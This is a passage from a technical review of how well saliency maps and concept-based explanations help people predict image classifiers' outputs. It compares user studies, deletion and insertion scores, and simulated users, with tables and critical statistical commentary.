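| None | 61.6% (1.00) | 75.2% (1.00) | 59.9% (1.00) |
| Uninformative map | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
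| Plain gradient | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13)* | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11)* | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20)* | 85.0% (1.13)* | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22)* | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34)* | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

#### A classifier that relied on the background

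For the first task, the researchers trained InceptionV1, a 2015 network, on a biased set of photographs so that it distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. The classifier was right on half of the images that participants saw. Grad-CAM (p < 0.001), occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034) all beat the baseline.

This task suits saliency maps because the rule is simple and the snow is obvious once a map highlights the background. People who saw Grad-CAM maps were already right 78 percent of the time after five examples. The baseline group did better than the 50 percent expected from naming the animals, so some of its members probably noticed the snow without help.

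#### Leaves that laypeople cannot tell apart

The second classifier separated leaves of two families, Betulaceae (the birch family) and Celastraceae (the spindle tree family). Colin and colleagues picked this pair because the outline of a leaf does not reveal its family, so participants had to find subtler features, such as the veins or the edge. The crowdworkers were not botanists, so the researchers did not specifically control for prior knowledge.

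Plain gradients (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and Integrated Gradients (p = 0.03) beat the baseline by 8 to 10 points. The baseline group reached 75 percent from the examples alone.

Plain gradients had been among the least useful maps for huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the relevant feature matters. A gradient map can pick out a thin vein, but it breaks a large area such as a snowy background into scattered dots, which a viewer may not recognise as one feature. Grad-CAM's coarse cells suit large areas better than thin veins. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the leaf data barely support it. Grad-CAM scored only about 2 points below plain gradients, a gap that chance could easily produce. One method's improvement over the baseline was significant and the other's narrowly missed significance, but this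 does not show that the two methods differ.

SmoothGrad was the only method to beat the baseline in two tasks, and the paper calls it the most useful of the six. But Grad-CAM has a slightly higher average Utility over all three tasks, at 1.11 compared with 1.09 for SmoothGrad.

#### Foxes that the classifier confuses

In the third task, participants predicted whether ResNet50, a 2016 network, would classify an ImageNet photograph as a kit fox or a red fox. The network often confuses the two, so the researchers could again use a set of images half of which it misclassified. No method beat the baseline, and five of the six groups shown maps scored below it, though the differences between the eight groups were not significant.

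This null result is fairly informative because it makes a benefit as large as in the other two tasks very unlikely, at least for these photographs. The six map groups averaged 56.7 percent, against 59.9 percent without maps. The published test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between people, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −8 to +1 points for the effect of a map.

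The uninformative maps made little difference in any task. Scores fell by 3 and 4 points in two tasks and rose by 2 in the leaf task. Changes this small could be chance, so they are weak support for Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The results do show that Grad-CAM's 21-point gain for huskies and wolves did not come merely from having a picture to look at.

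### Faithfulness and complexity

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons why maps failed for the foxes. The first was that the maps were unfaithful, meaning they did not reflect what drove the classifier's output. But the fox maps were no less faithful than the others by the deletion score, an automatic measure of faithfulness.

Faithfulness did not predict which methods helped in the other tasks either. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. Two other automatic scores were no better at predicting usefulness.

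This result is a reason not to use a deletion score in place of a user study, but it does not show that faithfulness is unimportant to people. With six methods, a correlation within one task must exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be significant, so a moderate relationship would usually go undetected. The methods also differ in how their maps look. If the most faithful maps are also the noisiest, the harm from noise could cancel the benefit of faithfulness.

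An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only the accuracy of the explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, did this with 200 people and a simulated classifier of time series, which are plots of a value over time. They had set the classifier's decisions, so they knew which stretch of each plot determined its class. Four groups saw heatmaps that overlapped with this stretch by 100, 85, 70 and 55 percent, respectively. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it, and could see the heatmaps throughout.

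People predicted less accurately with 70 or 55 percent overlap than with 100 percent. Accuracy did not fall further from 70 to 55 percent, and the comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance. Faithfulness can therefore affect predictions when it varies enough, but smaller differences between methods may have no visible effect. The experiment did not use images, and the size of the effect could be quite different for photographs because people can use what they know about the objects in them.

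The second possible reason was that the maps were too complex to understand. An ideal measure of a picture's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce it, but this can't be computed in general. Colin and colleagues instead used the file size of each map compressed as a JPEG, since simpler pictures produce smaller files.

Map simplicity correlated strongly with usefulness for huskies and wolves. This may be specific to the task, because a smooth blob marks a snowy background well. The results for leaves were inconclusive. The fox maps were not notably more complex than the rest, so complexity does not explain their failure.

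### Where the classifier looks and what it sees there

The third explanation is that a saliency map shows where the important evidence is but not what it is. Suppose a map highlights a fox's ears. The classifier might be responding to their size, their shape or the colour of the fur, and the map could look the same in each case. Viewers can work out what the evidence is when the relevant regions of the two classes look obviously different, as snow and grass do, but knowing the location may not help much when the regions look alike.

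Colin and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes were. They cut out the patches that each map marked as most important and compared them with LPIPS, a measure that approximates how different two image patches look to people. They then subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
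| Plain gradient | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Gradient times input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |

The paper reports a strong negative correlation between similarity and Utility, about −0.75 over all 18 pairs of scores. Maps tended to help less when they highlighted similar-looking regions. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop helping above some threshold of similarity, however faithful or simple they are.

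In the table, Integrated Gradients on leaves is an exception to this threshold. Its similarity score of 0.411 is higher than any of the fox scores, yet it beat the baseline significantly. High similarity alone therefore doesn't explain why the fox maps were useless.

The 18 points are also far from independent. The six scores in a task share the same classifier, images and baseline group, so the explanation of why one task failed rests on a comparison of three tasks. With three points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.997 in magnitude to be significant. Within the tasks, the correlation is about −0.97 for huskies and wolves, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes. Only the first is significant, and it concerns differences among the maps in a task where they worked.

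The tasks differed in many other ways that could explain the failure. The husky classifier followed one simple rule, which the researchers had built in through biased training. ResNet50 had learned 1,000 classes, and it may confuse the two fox classes for many small reasons that differ between photographs. If so, there was no short rule for participants to find, and 15 examples would not have been enough with any kind of explanation.

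It is true that a saliency map shows the location of important features but not their content. That doesn't establish that this omission caused the failure. If it did, explanations that also describe the content should help people predict the classifier's output on the fox images.

### Explanations made of concepts

All four researchers behind the Utility study also worked on CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), a method designed to supply the missing content. In one example, a ResNet50 classifies a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap marks part of the picture but doesn't help explain the mistake. CRAFT identifies two influential concepts: dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear when they clear snow.

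CRAFT finds such concepts in images that the classifier assigns to the same class. It cuts the images into crops and records the activations inside the network for each crop as one row of a matrix $A$. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to $A$:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^{\mathsf{T}} \rVert_F^2.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, represented as a pattern of activations, and $U$ gives the strength of each concept in each crop. No entry can be negative, so every crop is a sum of concepts. A viewer sees each concept as the few crops where it is strongest. If those crops seem to mix several ideas, the program can repeat the search in an earlier layer to separate the ideas.

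To find out which concepts matter, the program randomly weakens them by multiplying each by a factor $M_i$ between 0 and 1, and observes the output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the factors of all the other concepts. The numerator is the variation in the output that remains, on average, when everything except concept $i$ is fixed. The index therefore includes effects that the concept has only in combination with others. Finally, CRAFT draws a heatmap for each concept to show where it appears in a given photograph.

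Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the same three tasks, along with a version of CRAFT without the heatmaps and an older concept method called ACE. ACE divides images into segments and groups those that cause similar activations.

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
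| CRAFT | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

CRAFT scored 12 points higher than Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves. The heatmaps account for much of this lead, since people who saw only the concepts scored about as well as people with Grad-CAM. In that task, content and location together were more useful than either alone. On leaves, CRAFT scored only 1 point higher than SmoothGrad, too little to show that concepts helped more than a good saliency map.

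The fox images directly tested the idea that people needed to know the content, and CRAFT did not help with them. Its Utility was 0.87, below that of all six saliency methods. ACE did even worse, with accuracy under 50 percent. Fel and colleagues say that no method exceeded the baseline, but the scores suggest that the concepts may have misled people. The concepts could have been poor, so the result does not refute the hypothesis, but nobody had yet shown that adding content solves the problem the hypothesis was meant to explain.

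Comparisons between the two studies need some caution because Fel and colleagues recruited new participants only for the concept methods, 22 to 32 per group, and reused the earlier scores for the baseline and the saliency maps. Both studies used Mechanical Turk workers, but the later one required 5,000 completed jobs, while the earlier one required 10,000 or a special qualification. Differences between the two pools of workers could shift every concept score up or down. Such a shift could easily explain a 1-point lead for leaves, though probably not a 33-point gain over the baseline for huskies and wolves.

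### A new test with different images

CRAFT scored much lower in a later study. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) followed the same procedure with participants from Prolific, another online platform, and kept 465 after screening. They replaced the leaf images with images of otters and beavers and reran every condition, including the baseline.

Their own method, VisionLogic, first finds a small set of internal features that is enough to reproduce the classifier's prediction. It then blurs regions of the photograph until a feature switches off, and highlights the region that had this effect. The highlighted region's influence on the feature has therefore been tested directly.

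| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% (1.00) | 89.0% (1.00) | 85.7% (1.00) |
| Uninformative map | 63.0% (0.92) | 88.8% (1.00) | 79.7% (0.93) |
| ACE | 68.7% (1.01) | 85.5% (0.96) | 80.0% (0.93) |
| CRAFT | 60.5% (0.89) | 89.4% (1.00) | 78.5% (0.92) |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% (1.25) | 98.1% (1.10) | 83.8% (0.98) |

For huskies and wolves, people who trained with CRAFT scored 60.5 percent, compared with 94.5 percent in the original study. The two baselines differed by only 7 points, so the drop cannot be due to a generally weaker group of participants. The photographs, the participants' platform and the concepts that CRAFT extracted may all have differed between the studies. Geng and colleagues were also comparing CRAFT with their own competing method. Until the cause is known, neither 1.53 nor 0.89 is a reliable estimate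 of how much CRAFT helps people.

Baseline accuracy on the fox task was 86 percent, compared with 60 percent in the original study. Participants may have been able to score well by naming the animal, which the original study prevented by including many of the classifier's mistakes. The rule may also have been easier to learn from examples. In either case, the two fox tasks measured different things. No explanation raised accuracy above the baseline in either task.

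The otter task again shows how a high baseline limits Utility. Accuracy from examples alone was 89 percent, so Utility could not exceed 1.12, and VisionLogic reached 1.10. With VisionLogic, the error rate was 83 percent lower than the baseline group's in the otter task and 54 percent lower in the husky and wolf task, even though Utility was higher for huskies and wolves, at 1.25.

Geng and colleagues also criticise the statistics in *CRAFT*. The standard analysis of variance assumes that scores within each group are roughly normally distributed and vary by similar amounts across groups, but accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the scores bunch up near that limit. Geng and colleagues used rank-based tests instead. For huskies and wolves, VisionLogic beat all four other conditions, including the baseline (p = 0.03). For otters and beavers, they report significant differences only with ACE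 and CRAFT. The choice of test probably matters less for the original saliency maps, since most of those groups scored well below 100 percent.

*ConSim* (2025) uses the same procedure, but a language model studies the examples and explanations and makes the predictions in place of a person.

### Guessing the wrong label

An earlier study found something similar to the fox result, and its participants could see the maps while they answered. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed crowdworkers ImageNet photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. Workers knew the correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. The other four were random ImageNet classes. Some workers also saw five maps of the photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three that showed only the 20, 40 or 50 percent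 of the image that best preserved the classifier's output.

This design deals with prior knowledge differently from a balanced test. It leaves the correct label out of the options, so recognising the object does not help on its own.

Accuracy was lower with the maps in both of the study's experiments. In the first, workers were 81 percent accurate without maps and 73 percent accurate with them, but the two conditions used different photographs, and most of the workers took part in both. The second experiment was better controlled because it used the same 200 photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers, who gave 2,000 answers in total. Accuracy was 73 percent without maps and 63 percent with them (p < 0.01).

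Workers without maps did far better than the 20 percent expected from guessing, probably because the options gave a lot away. If a classifier mistakes one object for another that looks similar, the wrong label will usually stand out among four random ones. Shen and Huang sorted the mistakes by type, and the harm from maps was concentrated where this kind of common sense should work best:

| Type of mistake in the second experiment | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
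|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| It chose a class that looks similar | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| It relied on the surroundings | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The official label was itself wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

The drops for similar-looking classes and for surroundings were significant, and both also appeared in the first experiment. In one photograph from the surroundings group, the classifier output "shower curtain" for a bathroom with no curtain. A worker who looks at the whole scene can easily guess this label, but one who concentrates on a few highlighted patches may not. The gains in the first two rows were small and not significant, but they fit the same account, since a map could help when the mistake depends on one part of the picture.

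Shen and Huang suggest other reasons, including that the mapping methods may work badly where the classifier fails. Because workers saw all five maps together, the study cannot show which maps did the harm, or whether one map alone would have helped. The p-value also accounts for variation between photographs but not between workers. The group with maps had only 42 people and the group without had 63, so some of the 10-point gap could come from differences between the groups.

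### Choosing between four explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed participants a photograph and four explanations, each for a different class, with the class names removed so that they could not help. In the output-prediction task, participants had to choose the class that the classifier had predicted. In a second task, they had to choose the correct class. Guessing would give 25 percent accuracy in both. Each experiment had 50 participants.

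Using Grad-CAM maps for photographs of birds, participants identified the classifier's output 69.2 percent of the time when the classifier was right and 53.6 percent when it was wrong. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 48.0 and 35.6 percent. When the classifier misidentified a bird, participants chose the correct species 26.4 percent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. The maps therefore contained some usable information about the output, but much less about whether it was correct.

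The results for BagNet are more surprising, because participants could in principle have worked out the prediction from the heatmaps. BagNet scores small regions of an image separately, adds up the scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. The four heatmaps show these regional scores, so the predicted class always has the strongest heatmap. Yet participants identified that class only 50.4 percent of the time for correctly classified birds and 30.0 percent for misclassified ones. Kim and colleagues think the heatmaps for the top few classes look too similar to the human eye.

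Like the heatmap study by Bilgiç and colleagues, these tasks measure how well people read an explanation, not predictive power. They also had no group without explanations, because participants given four unnamed options and no maps would have had no basis for choosing.

*HIVE* also covers classifiers whose explanations compare parts of a photograph with stored image patches, called prototypes. One of them, ProtoTree, decides with a tree of 511 nodes. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues showed participants the path the classifier had taken and asked them to make only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues object to such adjustments. They argue that an explanation's complexity is part of its quality, and that removing it by hand makes the comparison with simpler methods unfair. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that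 *HIVE* hides the strength of each match and sorts the prototypes by class, although many of these classifiers do not. A low score may therefore reflect the altered explanation rather than the original. The train-then-predict procedure can use explanations in their original form, but participants would probably ignore a tree of 511 nodes and learn from the examples.

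## Replacing participants with automatic scores or simulated users

A small user study is fairly cheap, but comparing many versions of a saliency method can get expensive. Colin and colleagues put their own cost at about $50 for each method and task, so testing 40 versions on three tasks would cost $6,000 at that rate. Recruiting and screening participants also takes time, and people vary so much that a study with 30 participants would usually miss a small improvement. Researchers have therefore tried replacing participants, either with a score computed directly from the saliency map and the classifier or with a model trained to make predictions in their place.

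In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) also objected to human evaluation on principle. They argued that leaving people out is fairer to the classifier, because a map that correctly highlights the background will agree poorly with a box that a person has drawn around the object. This is a good argument against using human annotations as the standard, but it doesn't apply to tests of predictive power, where the classifier's own output determines the right answer.

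### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that many researchers now use to measure faithfulness. The deletion score takes four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the saliency map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour, run the classifier and record its confidence in the original class.
3. Continue down the ranking until none of the photograph is left.
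4. Plot the confidence against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A low score is good because it means the confidence fell quickly. The insertion score instead measures confidence as pixels are restored, most important first, to a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, so a high score is good.

With patches instead of pixels, let $P$ be the set of all $n$ patches and $T_k$ the $k$ patches that the map ranks highest. Then

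$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f_c(P \setminus T_{k-1}) + f_c(P \setminus T_k)}{2}.$$

The insertion score has the same form, with $T_{k-1}$ and $T_k$ as the visible patches.

In the invented photograph of two goldfinches, one bird covers patches A and B, and the other covers C and D. The classifier's confidence is 0.9 if at least one whole bird is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose one map ranks the patches A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D.

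| Patches removed | Confidence with order A, B, C, D | Confidence with order A, C, B, D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The deletion score of the A, B, C, D map is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.6. The A, C, B, D map scores (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.4, which is better, because removing A and C first damages both birds. Insertion favors the A, B, C, D map, which scores 0.6 against 0.4 because restoring A and B first brings back a whole bird. A developer's choice of map would therefore depend on which of the two scores they used.

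Every point on these curves is a value of $f_c(N)$, the same quantity that participants have to work out from the explanation in an occlusion question. For a deletion score, nobody has to infer anything from the map, because a program hides patches in the order of the map's ranking and records the confidence. The score also depends only on that ranking. Squaring every (positive) value in a map would leave its score unchanged, even though it could turn a broad highlighted area into a few bright dots that a viewer would interpret differently.

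#### Choices that change the score

Deletion and insertion have the same problem with fills as occlusion questions. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image because the classifier might mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. They didn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. The paper favors deletion because it starts with images close to the real photograph, whereas insertion from a black canvas starts far from it. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that both scores depend heavily on the first few pixels. Some studies stop after 3.6, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels, according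 to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

A developer who screens explanation methods with one of these scores could discard a useful method before testing it with people. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* reports insertion scores for occlusion maps that were clearly worse than a random baseline on two of four networks (0.154 against 0.233, and 0.115 against 0.166). Yet in Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf task, occlusion maps raised people's accuracy by 13 points. The networks and photographs were different, so the results don't contradict each other.

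### How consistent the scores are

An automatic score is of little use for choosing a method if it ranks the methods differently on every photograph. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured this consistency with a statistic from psychological testing, Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings from different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would.

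Tomsett and colleagues tested scores closely related to deletion on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. They found that the scores could be unreliable for individual maps and sensitive to implementation details. Scores meant to measure faithfulness also seemed to measure different things. The experiments used one small network, so the problem could be better or worse for full-sized photographs.

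In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) applied the same check to a different family of scores, using larger images. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from a target class and two from other classes, and made a saliency map for the target class. Their precision score is the share of the map's positive importance that falls on the two target photographs. A map that spreads its importance evenly scores 0.5.

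For ResNet50, the rankings by precision were fairly consistent, with an alpha of 0.88 for squares that mixed tabby cats with sports cars and 0.71 for squares from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For VGG11, a smaller network, alpha stayed below 0.6. A score that is consistent for one network may therefore not be consistent for another. The scores that Fresz and colleagues tested also usually disagreed about which methods were best.

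Even a perfectly consistent score can fail to measure whether a saliency map helps people. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with all its importance on one pixel of a target photograph would score perfectly but help no one.

### Whether the scores track human performance

Colin and colleagues found no sign that deletion scores predicted which maps helped people, but they compared only six methods. Other researchers have compared scores with human performance across individual photographs or classes, which gives them more data points.

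#### Judging whether a label is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) showed people a photograph with the label and confidence from ResNet-34, a 2015 network, and asked whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the regions that best preserve the confidence), a map, made without the classifier, of the most prominent object, or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. The main study had 320 lay participants, 161 for ImageNet photographs and 159 for dog breeds.

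| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the real saliency maps did not differ significantly from the map made without the classifier. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and similar photographs made people significantly less accurate than no explanation did. The classifier was wrong on about two thirds of the test images, half of which Nguyen and colleagues had altered to fool it. Anyone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent, higher than any group's average on dog breeds.

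Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores for 150 correctly classified photographs from each collection. Each score measures how well a map matches a hand-drawn box around the object, for example by checking whether the map's brightest point falls inside the box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22, and even the highest accounts for only 5 percent of the variation in accuracy. In every other case, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

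These correlations probably understate the real relationships. Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map, so the measured accuracy for a photograph was usually 0, 50 or 100 percent. This much noise would weaken the correlation with any score. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't test deletion or insertion, so the question about those scores remains open. Participants could see the classifier's label, so they were judging its output rather than predicting it.

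#### Estimating a classifier's accuracy

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, included the deletion and insertion scores. They analysed data from 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps and estimated the percentage of the class's images that ResNet50 classifies correctly. They then saw six more photographs of the class and predicted which ones ResNet50 would classify correctly.

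| Map | Average error of the accuracy estimates | Wrong predictions for single photographs | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 0.127 | 0.901 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 0.069 | 0.850 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 0.128 | 0.874 |

Estimating accuracy is different from predicting single outputs, because someone can correctly estimate that a classifier gets about 80 percent of goldfinches right without knowing which ones it gets wrong. The predictions for the six photographs are closer to a test of predictive power, and participants did poorly on them. ResNet50 classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the six were typical, a participant who always answered "right" would have been wrong only about 25 percent of the time. The study had no group without maps,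 so it can't show whether any of the maps helped.

Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users. But Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven automatic scores, including deletion, even though earlier theoretical work had found that it largely recovers parts of the input image. Grad-CAM did have the best insertion score, but with only three methods, a score has a one in three chance of picking the best one by luck.

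Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may have come from its presentation. Kares and colleagues laid the Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph, but the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the Guided Backpropagation maps. The original photograph also appeared above every map, which should have reduced the difference. Deletion and insertion scores do not depend on how the maps are presented.

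Within each group, Kares and colleagues tested whether people made better accuracy estimates for the classes whose maps had better scores. Better (lower) deletion scores went with better estimates in two of the three groups. A score 0.05 lower went with estimates about 2.2 points closer for Guided Backpropagation and 1.2 points closer for LIME. Insertion scores had no significant relationship with the estimates in two groups, and in the LIME group better insertion scores went with worse estimates.

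The deletion result is less convincing than it looks. There were only 12 classes, and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so its p-values are probably too small. A deletion curve also starts at the classifier's confidence in the whole photograph, so photographs with low confidence tend to get low deletion scores from any map. The score may therefore partly reflect the class instead of the quality of the explanation. Kares and colleagues did not report this analysis for predictions about single photographs, which would have been more relevant to predictive power.

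#### Giving people and a network the same regions

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues compared people with a network more directly by having both classify images in which only the most important regions were visible. When Grad-CAM chose the regions, people and the network both did well on indoor scenes and landscapes but had trouble with objects. The pattern was the opposite for XRAI, which highlights connected regions. People and the network disagreed much more when other people had chosen the regions, by hand or through their eye movements.

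The insertion score also measures how well a classifier recognises an image from the regions that a map ranks highest. The agreement on Grad-CAM and XRAI suggests that such a score might sometimes indicate how well people would recognise the image from the same regions. But recognising a lighthouse from a fragment is a different task from predicting what a classifier will output for it.

### Training a model to take the participant's place

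A simulated user is closer to a user study than a deletion score is, because it has to answer the same questions. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a model on the information that a participant would receive. For forward simulation, each training example contains an input $x$, an explanation $E(x,f)$ and the correct answer $f(x)$. The trained model $g$ then makes predictions for new inputs, and its score is

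$$\Pr\big[g(x, E(x,f)) = f(x)\big].$$

This is the definition of predictive power with $g$ in place of the person $\psi$. The researcher trains a separate model for each explanation method and compares the models' scores. Chen and colleagues intend this to help choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace the user study.

They compared simulated users with people on three tasks, all with tabular data:

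- **Forward simulation:** predicting a classifier's output from census data about a person. The human results come from *Evaluating Explainable AI*.
- **Counterfactual questions:** predicting whether a model's price for a piece of furniture would rise if the furniture were longer.
- **Finding a data error:** deciding whether a model's training data had a particular fault, in which an average had replaced some people's ages.

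For the furniture and data-error tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 Mechanical Turk workers per explanation. The simulated scores below are from the runs where they gave the model the most information, which was 1,000 training examples or, for the data-error task, 1,000 data points per question.

| Task | Explanation | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
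| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual questions | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Finding a data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

(Anchors gives a rule that is nearly always enough for the prediction, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.)

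The simulated users scored highest with the explanations that helped people most. In the furniture task, people with LIME did significantly better than every other group, and in the data-error task, people with SHAP or GAM did significantly better than the rest. The simulated scores were 12 to 36 points higher than people's, so they don't predict how well people will do. Small differences between simulated scores didn't hold for people either. In the furniture task, the simulated user did slightly better with SHAP than without an explanation, while people did slightly worse.

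The match on forward simulation is less impressive than it looks because the simulated user could see the LIME explanations during the test, and these included LIME's own prediction of the output. When Chen and colleagues gave the simulated user only LIME's feature weights, its accuracy fell from 100 to 96.3 percent. People in *Evaluating Explainable AI* had a harder task because they made their forward predictions without seeing the explanations.

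#### What a simulated user can miss

People can misread an explanation in ways that a trained model does not. In the furniture task, participants with SHAP scored 41.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 35 to 48), which is worse than guessing. A likely reason appeared in a pilot study, where many participants thought that a positive importance score for length meant a longer item would cost more, which does not follow. Chen and colleagues shortened the instructions to discourage this mistake, but some participants may still have made it. The simulated user learned how to use the scores from the correct answers, not from a prior idea of what "importance" means.

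A simulated user can also process far more information than a person. Chen and colleagues limited the furniture task to two features because pilot participants struggled with three or more. A trained model could have used more features easily, so testing with a model might have favoured a complicated explanation that no participant could use.

The same problem could be severe for saliency maps. In Kim and colleagues' study of BagNet, the predicted class always had the strongest of the four heatmaps, but people often failed to pick it out. A program could have identified it every time by adding up the values in each heatmap and picking the largest total. A simulated user could learn to do this, which would give the heatmaps a perfect score.

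Chen and colleagues' only experiment with saliency maps doesn't show whether simulated users can predict how much the maps help people. They trained models to detect whether a classifier of dog breeds had learned from randomly mislabelled photographs. A model given the photograph and the classifier's prediction was right over 95 percent of the time, while one given the photograph and a saliency map was right 50 to 65 percent of the time. This fits an earlier user study, in which people mostly relied on the prediction to find such errors. But the model given the map didn't receive the prediction, so the experiment doesn't show whether a map helps when the prediction is already available.

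To compare simulated users with people more fairly, researchers can give the simulated user only as many examples as a participant would see and hide the explanations during the test, as Pruthi and colleagues did with their language-model students. With 16 training examples instead of 1,000, the simulated user's accuracy on forward simulation was 86.3 percent with LIME's weights and 82.3 percent without an explanation. These figures are closer to human scores, but the 4-point gap is within the variation between training runs.

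A language model can also be the simulated user, as in *ConSim*. It can learn from a few examples, and its training has already covered what foxes and snow look like, or at least how people describe them. This makes it more like a human participant than a model trained from scratch is, but it may also predict the classifier's output by naming the object. Tests with a language model therefore need the same balanced images and no-explanation baseline as tests with people. Only a user study of the same task can show whether the explanations that help the model also help people.

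## Judging whether correct prediction shows understanding

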